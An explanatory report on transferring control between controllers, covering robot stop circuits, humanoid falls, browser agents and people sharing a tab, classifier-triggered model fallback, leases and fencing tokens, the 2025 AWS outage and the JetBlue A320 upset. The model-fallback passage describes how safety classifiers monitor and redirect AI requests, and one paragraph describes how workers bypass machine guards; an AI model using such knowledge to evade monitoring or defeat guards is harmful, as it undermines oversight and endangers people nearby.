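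Vibration loosens terminals and can briefly open contacts or move a switch out of position. General Motors recalled millions of cars in 2014 because a jolt or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition from "run" to "accessory". This cut the engine and disabled the airbags, and the company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. A robot's mode selector could slip in the same way if it turns too easily. If a jolt turns the key from "manual" to "automatic", the robot should stop and require a deliberate restart rather than transfer control to the planner.

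Dust can jam the plunger of a door switch so that it stays in after the door has opened. Moisture can bridge two terminals and imitate a closed contact, or distort a sensor reading. In February 2008 a US Air Force B-2 bomber crashed on take-off in Guam after moisture had distorted the readings of three of its 24 air-pressure sensors. The flight computers calculated a false airspeed and angle and pitched the nose up sharply. Moisture can also make both channels of a stop circuit fail together if they run through the same connector, unless the safety relay can detect current leaking from one to the other.

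People also defeat guards on purpose. Some door switches sense a magnet on the door, so a loose magnet taped to the switch makes the door appear shut. Others need a metal key fixed to the door, and a spare key left in the switch has the same effect. A 2006 survey by the German accident insurers found that about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed, permanently or at times. Coded switches that accept only one particular key make bypassing harder. Removing the reason to bypass a guard also helps, for example by providing a slow mode for jobs that people can't do with the gate closed.

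A bypassed gate also undermines the single-source rule. With a spare key in the gate switch, the cell registers the gate as shut while a technician is inside. If the selector is in automatic, the planner can move the robot at full speed, and none of the pendant's checks apply.

Electromagnetic interference can create false signals in wires and circuits. In the early 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration tested powered wheelchairs after reports that some had moved on their own near radio transmitters. In fields of 5 to 15 volts per metre, the brakes released, and as the field grew stronger, the wheels began to turn. A 5-watt hand-held radio with an ideal antenna produces about 16 volts per metre one metre away. A heavy contactor is unlikely to respond to such a field, but the electronics that control it may. ISO 10218 includes requirements for electromagnetic compatibility, though ISO's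 *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* does not cover severe conditions beyond the manufacturer's specifications, such as strong magnetic fields.

A wireless stop button adds the risk that its signal won't arrive. In July 2019 the operators of a 95 kg demonstration drone lost control of it at Goodwood in England, and its wireless kill switch had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace used by airliners, and fell near occupied houses when its battery ran down, according to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. A safer wireless stop uses a heartbeat, a regularly repeated signal, and the machine stops if that signal disappears. Part 1 of ISO 10218 refers to a separate standard for wireless controls, IEC 62745.

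The designer still has to choose how long the machine waits before stopping. Suppose the pendant sends 20 messages a second, and 1% of them get lost at random. A robot that stops after three missed messages in a row will stop needlessly about every 14 hours. If it waits for five, that happens about once in 16 years, but a necessary stop begins a tenth of a second later, and an arm moving at 2 m per second travels another 20 cm in that time. Real interference comes in bursts, so needless stops would be more frequent than this. A needless stop interrupts production if the robot is a bolted-down arm, but may make a two-legged robot fall over.

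### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

A standing humanoid constantly adjusts its joints to stay upright, so it falls if its power goes off. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds. "It can fall over and crush you," a safety engineer says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*.

A falling humanoid robot 1.7 m tall and weighing 80 kg can be roughly modelled as a rigid rod that pivots at its feet. If it is leaning by 2 degrees when the power fails, its head hits the floor after about 1.5 seconds, at about 7 m per second (25 km/h). A robot whose joints go limp folds up instead, which may be gentler, but the direction of its fall is hard to predict.

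A bolted-down arm is safe with no channel in command, and its whole stop circuit is designed to fail into that state. For a standing humanoid, that state is one of the two errors, because the robot can fall. Adding a second contactor in series makes it more certain that power goes off on request, but the extra part can also cut power by mistake. A measure that protects people near an arm can therefore endanger people near a humanoid.

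The fallback has to be an active controller that brings the robot down, so the stop becomes a switchover with several steps:

1. The arbiter blocks the learned controller's commands.
2. The lowering controller takes over the legs, while the arms stop or release whatever they are gripping.
3. The robot takes another step if it needs one, then kneels or sits.
4. Sensors confirm that the floor is supporting its body.
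5. Only then do the contactors cut the power.

The lowering controller has to run as a hot standby, since a robot that is already leaning could fall before a computer starts. It also needs its own connection to the joint motors and its own measurement of balance, or a single fault could disable both controllers.

Like the backup in a Simplex system, it can recover only from some states. In a standard simplified model of walking, a robot comes to rest by placing its foot ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of

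*v* × √(*h*/*g*),

where *v* is its speed, *h* the height of its centre of mass and *g* the acceleration of gravity. With *h* at 0.9 m, the square root is about 0.3 seconds. At 0.3 m per second the distance is 9 cm, which a foot already on the ground can probably cover. At 1 m per second it is 30 cm, so the robot has to take at least one more step. If a pallet or a person occupies that patch of floor, the lowering controller has no safe move. To keep a safe stop available, the learned controller would have to slow down before the robot reached such a place.

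Lowering the robot can also be wrong, for example when someone presses the stop button because the robot is standing over a person who has fallen. In that case the robot should stay upright and still, or step back. The fallback would need to detect where people are, and some suppliers are working on this. A director at Nvidia told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. That exchange carries the same risk of shared perception errors as Synergistic Simplex.

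No controller can help if the robot's battery fails. A second battery for the legs would keep them powered. Motors whose windings short-circuit when the power goes might also help, because a shorted motor resists turning. The robot would then sink slowly instead of dropping, though it could still topple.

Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a 176-pound humanoid called 4NE1. The company's founder told Mint that if the robot detects a problem such as an unresponsive knee, it tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself. That sequence fits the needs described above, but tests would have to show how often the robot recovers and how far from its feet it lands when it doesn't. Agility, an American maker, runs its humanoids inside a plexiglas cage at one car-parts factory so that they can't fall on anyone.

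### Incidents and new standards

The publicly reported incidents so far involved unwanted movement, not loss of power. Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Manufacturers told the newspaper in mid-2026 that they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid. This is weak evidence of safety, because it comes from the manufacturers and few humanoids have worked close to people. Exposure is growing quickly. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to exceed 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots from fostering emotional* (2026).

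ISO 10218 offers little help with falls. Part 1 excludes mobility hazards when a robot arm is attached to a mobile platform. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards body ASTM, Prather lists dynamic stability among the risks that existing standards do not cover. Prather also led a study group of more than 60 people. According to The Robot Report, the group's framework calls for measures of stability and tests of how robots respond to a fall. Such tests could compare using a controller to lower the robot with simply cutting its power.

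ISO is writing a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1. It approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). The text has reached the committee-draft stage, and ISO aims to publish it around May 2028. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, which "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include four-legged and wheeled balancing robots as well as humanoids.

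The draft's scope leaves two large gaps. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not have applied to the restaurant or to the performance where the child was kicked. ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for robots outside industry. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A remotely steered humanoid falls just as hard when its power fails, and it can also lose its commands if the radio link fails.

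China announced its first national system of standards for humanoids in early 2026, including a section on safety and ethics, according to *КМГ* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. In December its industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard, mainly about privacy and emotional dependence. The proposal would let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, Global Times reports. Safely turning off a robot's motors is harder, and the ISO group does not expect to publish its requirements for another year and a half.

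## AI agents and people sharing one browser or record

Unlike a humanoid robot, which may topple if it stops, an AI agent that uses a browser can stop at almost any moment because a web page stays as it is when nobody touches it. But commands the agent has already sent may still take effect. For example, a shop's server may complete an order after the agent has stopped, and a person who takes over may then place the same order again.

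These agents are language models that read web pages, click and type. The agent is the primary channel and the person is the fallback, although the person also takes over for planned steps such as signing in.

### Taking over a tab in Chrome

In January 2026 Google launched auto browse, which lets its Gemini model carry out tasks in Chrome. The agent works in its own marked tab while the person visits other sites (9to5Google, 2026). The person can press "Take over task" at any time. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists steps the agent may leave to the person, such as final payments, accepting terms of service and creating accounts. After finishing such a step, the person presses "Give back task".

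Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, manages these handovers by storing a single state for each task. In some states only the agent can interact with the task's tabs, and in others only the person can. A task can't be in two states at once, so the agent and the person can't both have control. An extra check crashes the program if a running task ever counts as under both kinds of control or neither, which could happen if a programmer added a new state and forgot to assign it to a side.

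When the person takes over, Chrome by default cancels the action in progress and rejects new ones. It can cancel only what is still happening in the browser, so a website may still process a form that a click has already sent. This is a good reason to leave the final payment to the person.

Chromium became stricter about rejecting new actions on paused tasks. In a version from November 2025, before the launch, it explicitly rejected them only if the agent had paused the task. If the person had paused it, a new action could have returned the task to the agent's control unless another part of Chrome blocked it. The list of permitted state changes did not include this one, but the code enforced that list only in test builds. By June 2026, the code rejected new actions after either kind of pause.

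A task can also wait for the person's answer without handing over the tab. The code treats this state as agent control, so the person can't use the page, but it also rejects new actions from the agent. Neither can work on the page until the person answers in the side panel or takes over.

In a comment, Chromium engineers describe a remaining bug. It can occur when a person takes over while the agent is clicking a button, then quickly gives the task back, and the agent starts a new action. If the cancelled click takes unusually long to report that it has ended, the code can mistake that report for the result of the new action. The agent might then repeat a step that had worked. Numbering each action and ignoring reports with an old number would prevent this.

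Chrome's exclusivity applies to a tab, not to the account being used in it. The agent can use sites where the person is signed in, so the person could change the same shopping basket in another tab while the agent is working. Only the shop's server could prevent their changes from conflicting.

The "Stop" button in Chrome's side panel has a similar limit. If the person presses it while Gemini Spark, Google's more general agent, is browsing, Spark may continue the task in a remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the whole task, the person has to press a different "Stop" button in Spark's text box. Someone who pressed the first button because the agent was about to make a mistake may be surprised that the task can continue.

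### What the agent sees, and what it checks on its return

During a takeover the person may type a password, so developers often limit what the agent can see as well as what it can do. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer that pauses when a site asks for a sign-in. The person fills in a secure form that sends the username and password directly to the browser, where the model can't see them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an earlier product, since withdrawn, that took no screenshots while the person controlled the browser.

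Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out browsers for other companies' agents. AWS's *Live view and session replay (console)* describes controls that let a person watch a session, take it over and release it. *Managing Browser Sessions*, also from AWS, explains that while a person enters a password, a developer's program can switch off the connection that carries the agent's commands. This keeps the agent out only if the program switches off the connection at the right time.

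| Product | What stops during a takeover | What the agent can't see | What happens when it resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | The current action, by default, and all new ones | Not stated | The software calling the agent must give it the browser's latest state |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | The task | The username and password in the secure form | It continues in the signed-in session |
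| ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | The task | The browser window | It tries to continue from its earlier state, and may have to restart the run or ask again |
| AWS's agent browser | Automation, if the developer's program switches it off | What the person enters meanwhile | The program switches automation on again |

An agent that does not observe the page during a takeover has out-of-date information about it when it resumes. In Chrome, a resumed task enters a "reflecting" state, from which the agent can plan its next action. The agent needs the latest state of the browser before it plans, but the code leaves this update to the software that called it and does not check that the update has happened.

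Even a fresh view of the page may not show the agent why something changed. Suppose an agent is booking a hotel for two nights, and the person takes over to sign in and also changes the stay to three. When the agent resumes, it can see the new dates, but not whether the person chose them or the website reset them. If it relies on its original instructions, it may change them back. The agent should list what has changed and ask about anything that conflicts with its plan, much as a pilot should compare the levers on two consoles before transferring control. None of these developers' documents describes an agent making this check.

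OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser where the person and ChatGPT can see the same page and ChatGPT can wait while the person signs in. This shared view makes it easier for each to notice what the other has changed, but gives the person less privacy.

A person also needs a working interface to take over from an agent. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes an August 2026 test in which ChatGPT's cloud browser sometimes asked the tester to take over when its interface had frozen. The agent had stopped and the tester couldn't take over, so neither controlled the browser. This only left the task unfinished, but the result might have been worse if the agent had stopped after cancelling one flight and before booking another.

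### Fallback from one model to another

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents automatic switches from a more capable model to a less capable one. The switches guard against misuse of the more capable model, not against its failure. Safety classifiers, which Anthropic describes as smaller AI systems, check each request and everything the model reads. If a classifier flags certain subjects, the less capable model answers instead. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5.

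| Model in use | Subject flagged | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Biology, chemistry and other life sciences | Opus 5 answers |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Some work on developing advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 may answer |
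| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | The request is blocked, with no fallback |

Because the classifiers also check files and search results, an agent could change models halfway through a task after opening a web page about toxicology.

When the classifier blocks the first model, the system reruns the same request on the second model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. Like a latched backup in a Simplex system, the second model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation instead pauses until the user decides what to do.

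Developers who build their own products on Claude have to opt in to fallback. Anthropic then retries the blocked turn on the fallback model and marks the result. The British government's AI Security Institute supports this feature in Inspect, its software for testing models. The institute says a tester can list up to three fallback models, which the system tries in order, and that only a classifier's decision triggers the switch, not a wrong answer from the first model.

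The models' actions can overlap even though the models take turns answering. A classifier can block the first model after it has started responding. In a programming task, the first model might already have started a long command that changes files. If that command kept running, its changes could conflict with the second model's work, and rerunning the request could repeat a step. Anthropic's two help pages explain the billing for a response blocked partway through, but not what happens to actions already under way. A safe switchover would stop those actions or wait for them to finish, then give the second model a list of what they had changed.

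### Locks that expire

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can control the whole screen of a Mac. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* explains that only one session can do this at a time. A session takes a lock with its first action on the screen and keeps it until the session exits, even if its task finishes earlier. A second session that tries to use the screen gets an error naming the session that holds the lock. Pressing Esc aborts the current action and returns control to the person, but the session keeps the lock. If the session crashes, the software releases the lock once it detects that the process has stopped.

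A session that has frozen but is still running passes that test, so it keeps the lock until someone closes it. This is reasonable on a single computer with its owner nearby, but it works less well across a network. A computer that stops responding may have crashed, stalled or lost its connection, and the other computers can't distinguish these cases.

A lease grants control for a fixed time, and the holder renews it regularly while working. If the holder crashes, the lease runs out and another program can take over without diagnosing the failure. With a 10-second lease, there may be no controller for up to 10 seconds after a crash. A shorter lease reduces this gap but is more likely to expire during a brief stall from which the holder would have recovered.

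A program that stalls for longer than its lease may resume and write to a record after another program has been granted control. Suppose program A stalls for 15 seconds just before writing, and its lease expires and passes to program B. A's late write could then overwrite B's. Fencing tokens, numbers that rise by one with each new grant, guard against this. Every write carries its sender's token, and the record rejects any token lower than the highest it has received, so it rejects A's write if B's has already arrived.

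| Time in seconds | Event | Result without tokens | Result with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A receives a 10-second lease and token 7 | | |
| 1 | A checks that its lease is valid, then stalls | | |
| 10 | The lease expires; B receives a new one and token 8 | | |
| 12 | B writes to the record | The record holds B's value | The record holds B's value and the number 8 |
| 16 | A wakes and sends its write | A's old value replaces B's | The record rejects token 7 and keeps B's value |

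A did check its lease, but it did so 15 seconds before writing. Checking again just before the write would make this error less likely but could not rule it out, because A could stall after the second check, or the network could delay the write. The check is reliable when it happens at the record itself, at the moment of writing.

The token blocks A's late write only if the record has already received B's higher token. If B reads the record at 11 seconds but doesn't present its token until it writes at 17, A's write at 16 still succeeds. B then overwrites A's change using information it read before that change. B can prevent this by presenting token 8 when it first reads the record.

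Most websites can't check a token from somebody else's agent, but many shared documents and databases offer similar protection through version numbers. For example, an agent can request that its changes be saved only if the document is still at version 41. If a person has edited the document since then, the save fails and the agent has to read the new version. This method needs no lease, so it suits people because they can edit without requesting permission every 10 seconds. Neither tokens nor version numbers can recall a sent email or reverse a completed payment.

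### Clocks and stalls

A lease can overlap with the next one even if nothing stalls, because two clocks may measure 10 seconds differently. Suppose the clock on the server that grants the leases runs 1% fast and A's runs 1% slow. The server ends the lease after 9.9 real seconds, but A continues for 10.1. For about 0.2 seconds, both A and B treat the lease as their own.

A can allow for this by stopping early. If a lease lasts *L* seconds and each clock may be wrong by a fraction *ε*, A should stop when its own clock has counted

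*L*(1 − *ε*)/(1 + *ε*)

seconds. For a 10-second lease and an error of 1%, that is 9.8 seconds. A should count from the moment it asked for the lease, because the server's answer takes time to arrive.

Ordinary computer clocks are much more accurate than this. If each had an error of 100 parts per million, the overlap would be about 2 milliseconds for a 10-second lease and about 17 seconds for a one-day lease. Sudden clock changes are more dangerous. If A compares the lease's expiry with the time of day and a correction sets its clock back by 30 seconds, A will continue for 30 seconds too long. A timer that only counts elapsed seconds avoids this problem, but some timers stop while a computer is asleep. Fencing tokens need no clock, since the record only has to compare 7 with 8.

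Many stalls and clock errors have physical causes.

| Physical cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Someone closes a laptop, or its battery runs low | The computer sleeps and its programs stop until it wakes |
| A fan fails or the room is too hot | The processor slows down to protect itself |
| A disk is wearing out | Programs wait while it repeatedly tries to read the same data |
| A damaged cable or radio interference disrupts the network | A write arrives late although its sender never stalled |
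| A clock's quartz crystal ages or changes temperature | The clock runs fast or slow |
| A computer's clock battery is flat | The clock restarts with the wrong time after a power cut |
| A time server loses its satellite signal | Its clock drifts without correction |

Google says that if Gemini Spark is working in a person's own Chrome browser and the person closes the laptop, it may continue in a remote browser. But the local browser may still have an unfinished action when the laptop wakes. Google's help page doesn't explain how the software prevents the two browsers from working on the same task. Google's servers could stop sending commands to the local browser, but they would also need to cancel any command already waiting there.

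### The Amazon outage of October 2025

An out-of-date check caused a major outage at AWS on 19 and 20 October 2025. The programs involved were conventional automation, not AI agents, but they shared a record as several agents might.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address directory. In AWS's Northern Virginia region, a program called the Planner regularly produced plans listing which servers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently from separate locations, so that the work could continue if one failed. Then the following happened:

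1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It started work but met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. That Enactor began a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one.
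5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left the address empty.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up this address could not connect to DynamoDB. The missing plan also prevented all three Enactors from applying any further plans, so having three of them did not help. Engineers had to restore the record by hand, and finished by 2:25 a.m.

The Enactors had a form of exclusivity because they made each update to an address as a transaction, an all-or-nothing change, so two Enactors could not leave a mixture of their plans there. But transactions alone did not stop an old plan from replacing a newer one.

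Checking the plan's age inside the transaction would have stopped the error at step 4. If the address already held a newer plan, the directory would have rejected the older one, as a record rejects an old fencing token. The clean-up would then have deleted an unused plan. A rule against deleting a plan in use would have been a weaker protection, because it would have left DynamoDB with an old list of servers instead of none. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the timing error and add protections against incorrect plans before restarting them. It did not specify those protections.

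The outage also disrupted a system of leases. AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines, and a management program must hold a lease on a machine before it can start new virtual servers there. The program needed DynamoDB to renew its leases, so they gradually expired. Existing virtual servers kept running normally. When DynamoDB returned, so many machines needed new leases that attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted some of the management programs, and by 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again.

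Later that morning, an automatic fallback made things worse. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers, use health checks to remove faulty equipment. Some new servers failed these checks only because their network settings had not yet arrived. The system removed working equipment, restored it when it passed the next check, and in some cases moved traffic away from whole locations. Engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. to bring the working equipment back, and turned it on again that afternoon.

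AWS's support website moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass a system holding account information if that system failed to respond. The system instead returned invalid data, so the bypass did not activate and the website locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

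## The Airbus A320 upset of October 2025: radiation and a computer switchover

A single subatomic particle can flip a bit in a chip and corrupt stored data even if every program has worked correctly. Airbus thinks this may explain why a JetBlue A320 pitched down in cruise on 30 October 2025, probably while one flight-control computer was taking over from another. The A320's flight-control software has no learned component, but the incident is still useful to designers of learned controllers because particles can flip bits in AI chips too, and Airbus and the regulators have documented the hazard and its consequences well.

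### How the computers divide command

An A320 pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down. The sidestick has no mechanical link to the elevators. Two of the computers are elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs. Normally ELAC 1 controls the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and ELAC 2 controls the elevators and the adjustable tailplane, according to *Flight Control Panels*, FlyByWire's flight simulator documentation.

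Estonia's safety investigation bureau (ESIB) lists the order in which computers take over pitch control in its report on a 2018 accident. The SECs in the table are simpler spoiler and elevator computers.

| In command of pitch | When | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| ELAC 2 | Normal flight | Full, including limits on pitch and speed |
| ELAC 1 | ELAC 2, or equipment it depends on, has failed | Full |
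| SEC 2 or SEC 1 | Neither ELAC can control pitch | Reduced |
| The pilots, using a mechanical trim wheel | No computer can control pitch | None |

An ELAC may control pitch only if its connections to both elevators and the tailplane all work, but a SEC needs only one of those three connections. The looser condition suits the last electronic fallback because it preserves some pitch control when the other connections have failed.

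*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a paper by Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes each flight control computer as two independent computers side by side, with different software. The command side moves the control surface, and the monitoring side checks that it does so correctly. If their results differ too much, relays disconnect the computer's outputs. The monitoring side can also close a valve on the hydraulic actuator, which then follows the surface passively while another actuator moves it. The next computer is already running as a hot standby, so it takes over almost at once, with at most a small jerk.

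Comparing two results can't show which one is wrong, so the computer gives up command whichever side has failed. The designers also have to choose how much disagreement to allow. The two sides do not share a clock, so they may read the same sensor at slightly different moments. If an elevator is moving at 20 degrees per second and the readings are 10 milliseconds apart, they differ by 0.2 degrees even though both are right. Too tight a threshold would disconnect healthy computers, but loosening it would let small errors through.

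In the accident that ESIB investigated, unnecessary disconnections left an A320 without elevator control. The A320's tailplane mechanism has switches that detect when a pilot is turning the trim wheel by hand. If they do not work, an ELAC can treat the pilot's input as a runaway tailplane and stop controlling pitch. During a training flight at Tallinn, the ELACs reported pitch faults several times, and the crew reset them. On a later take-off, both ELACs and both SECs lost pitch control, and the elevators stayed level while the student pulled back on the stick. The aircraft rose to 48 feet, hit the ground, climbed again and eventually landed short of the runway with both engines stopped. Everyone survived. The system had suppressed the message about the latest ELAC fault, as it does during take-off to avoid distracting pilots, so the crew did not know they had lost a layer of protection.

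Using two different types of computer protects against some common-cause failures. As evidence, Traverse and colleagues cite a flight on which an A320 lost both ELACs when its air conditioning failed, because a batch of ELACs contained a component that could not tolerate the specified temperature range.

### Flight 1230

JetBlue flight 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people aboard, cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped and it lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to NTSB text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The NTSB published its preliminary report (ENG26LA004) on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, but has not yet given a probable cause.

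The most specific public description of the failure is a short notice from the French accident investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, based on preliminary information from the American authorities. According to the notice, the nose-down movement "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover" and lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout, so the pilots were not flying manually when the movement began.

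In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Sieker (2025) assumes that the crew began the longer descent themselves after the upset, perhaps to prepare for a precautionary landing. That fits the NTSB's description of the rest of the flight as uneventful. Some early discussion had treated the incident as a ten-minute struggle for control.

Four to five seconds is a long time in a system whose standby should take over almost instantly. There are several possible reasons:

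- The command and monitoring sides may both have used the same corrupted value, so that they agreed on a wrong command.
- Their disagreement may have stayed below the threshold for a while.
- ELAC 1 may have started from unsuitable values when it took over, as a controller can without bumpless transfer.
- The switchover may have been quick, and most of the time may have gone on the aircraft's recovery.

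The published evidence does not show which of these happened. It also does not show whether a fault caused the switchover or the switchover caused the upset.

### How a particle flips a bit

Cosmic rays, mostly protons from outside the solar system, collide with atoms high in the atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, including neutrons. Large eruptions on the Sun can add more of these particles. A neutron that hits an atom in a silicon chip can knock out electrically charged fragments, which leave a short trail of charge. If enough charge collects in a memory cell, it changes a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It usually leaves the chip undamaged, and the next value written to the cell erases the evidence of the error.

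The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. If a computer stores an angle from 0 to 180 degrees in 16 bits, flipping the lowest bit changes the angle by less than 0.003 degrees, while flipping the highest bit changes it by 90 degrees.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each group of data bits. Each check bit records whether a particular selection of the data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A single flipped bit makes a unique combination of these checks fail, which identifies the bit to change back. The usual version corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two, but three can go undetected or cause it to change the wrong bit. Daniels (2026), an engineer who has worked on safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, points out in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that error-correcting memory also does not protect data inside the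 processor, such as values in its registers and cache.

Voting can also protect against processor errors. Three channels make the same calculation, and a voter passes on the result that at least two of them share. If each channel independently gives a wrong result once in 100,000 hours, and each error lasts an hour, two are wrong together in about 3 hours out of 10 billion. But the voter itself can fail, and a common-cause failure can make all three channels produce the same wrong result.

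Programmers can also keep three copies of critical values. Daniels did this in software for the A380's landing gear, storing one copy with every bit inverted. When one copy no longer matched, the program restored it from the other two. The inverted copy helps detect a fault that overwrites a whole area of memory with zeros, which three ordinary copies would miss because they would still agree. Pont (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, explains that a program can detect corruption with two copies but needs a third to recover the correct value.

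| Defence | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One flipped bit in a group; detects two | Flips inside the processor; some multiple flips |
| Command and monitoring pair | Any large disagreement between the two results | Errors that affect both sides; errors below the threshold |
| Voting among three channels | Any error in one channel | Shared inputs, shared mistakes, a faulty voter |
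| Three copies of a value | A change to one stored copy | A wrong value written to all three; values that nobody listed as critical |

In 2008, bad data caused an A330 upset despite duplicated equipment and without any known radiation. On Qantas flight 72, one of three units that measure airspeed and angle sent brief false readings. The other two units were available, but the flight-control software had a weakness in how it processed readings from one faulty unit. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart triggered that weakness, and the computers pitched the aircraft down. More than 100 people were hurt, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC.

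### What investigators know and what Airbus suspects

The injuries, the loss of height and the approximate duration of the movement are well established, as is a weakness in version L104 of the software when it runs on the older "ELAC B" hardware. EASA, the European aviation regulator, says a software update introduced this weakness.

Airbus (2025) attributed the event to radiation, saying in a public statement that analysis had revealed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". SIDC reports that the company tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and ruled out all of them except a single-event upset. Elimination is reasonable evidence here because a flipped bit leaves little to find afterwards, but it works only if the engineers thought of every possible cause.

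SIDC found no burst of energetic solar protons in progress on 30 October and considers an ordinary cosmic ray a more likely cause than solar activity. This makes the weakness more worrying, because cosmic rays arrive all the time, whereas airlines could avoid some flights during a solar storm.

Official documents have been less definite about the cause. In its text, the NTSB calls the design of the ELAC software a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The agency had the ELACs examined at the factory of their maker, Thales, and sent other components to their manufacturers. German investigators later joined the investigation, with Northrop Grumman LITEF, a maker of motion sensors, as their technical adviser. This may mean the investigation also covers those sensors.

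Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers point out that the French notice mentions a switchover but not solar radiation. The two explanations are compatible, because a flipped bit could have triggered the switchover from ELAC 2. But if the switchover would have pitched the aircraft down regardless of its trigger, protecting the data from bit flips would remove only one trigger.

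The reason L104 was more vulnerable than earlier versions is a matter of conjecture. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software lacked adequate protection for its data, such as triple copies. Pont wondered whether the larger program had left too little memory for duplicates, but called this pure speculation. Either idea would explain how a software change could expose a weakness in hardware that had flown for years. Airbus has not confirmed either.

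Because the upset followed the update so soon, Daniels also suspects that particles flip bits fairly often at cruising altitude and that most aircraft software copes with it. If flips were very rare, a newly exposed weakness would probably have stayed hidden for longer. One incident is weak evidence for this. Counts from aircraft would be better, and the A380 landing-gear software records every corruption it finds.

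### The return to older software

Airbus warned airlines on 28 November, in the alert *ATA 27* (2025), that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. It told them to replace L104 with the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA made this mandatory the same day with an emergency airworthiness directive, and the US regulator issued its own. EASA allowed each aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work.

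About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to Airbus (2025). The alert allowed three hours of labour per aircraft. Engineers could load the old software into some ELACs but had to replace others. They had to change both computers on each aircraft, because ELAC 1 would have been a poor fallback for ELAC 2 if both had the same weakness.

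Airbus's *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists L104 as a new enhancement, and the alert links it to a safety programme called Safety Beyond Standard. One feature of that programme limits how far the pilots can raise the nose after the aircraft has lost its normal protections, which delays a stall. Airbus's *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes this feature but does not specify which software version provides it. Aircraft that went back to L103+ lost whatever L104 had added, so removing one hazard may have slightly increased another. The choice is easy to defend because Airbus's worst case involved the structure of the aircraft.

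EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order on 22 July 2026. It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft but lets airlines install Airbus-approved ELAC versions other than L103+. It also requires them to amend their flight manuals. The stated reason is that an ELAC malfunction may have contributed, and radiation is again not mentioned.

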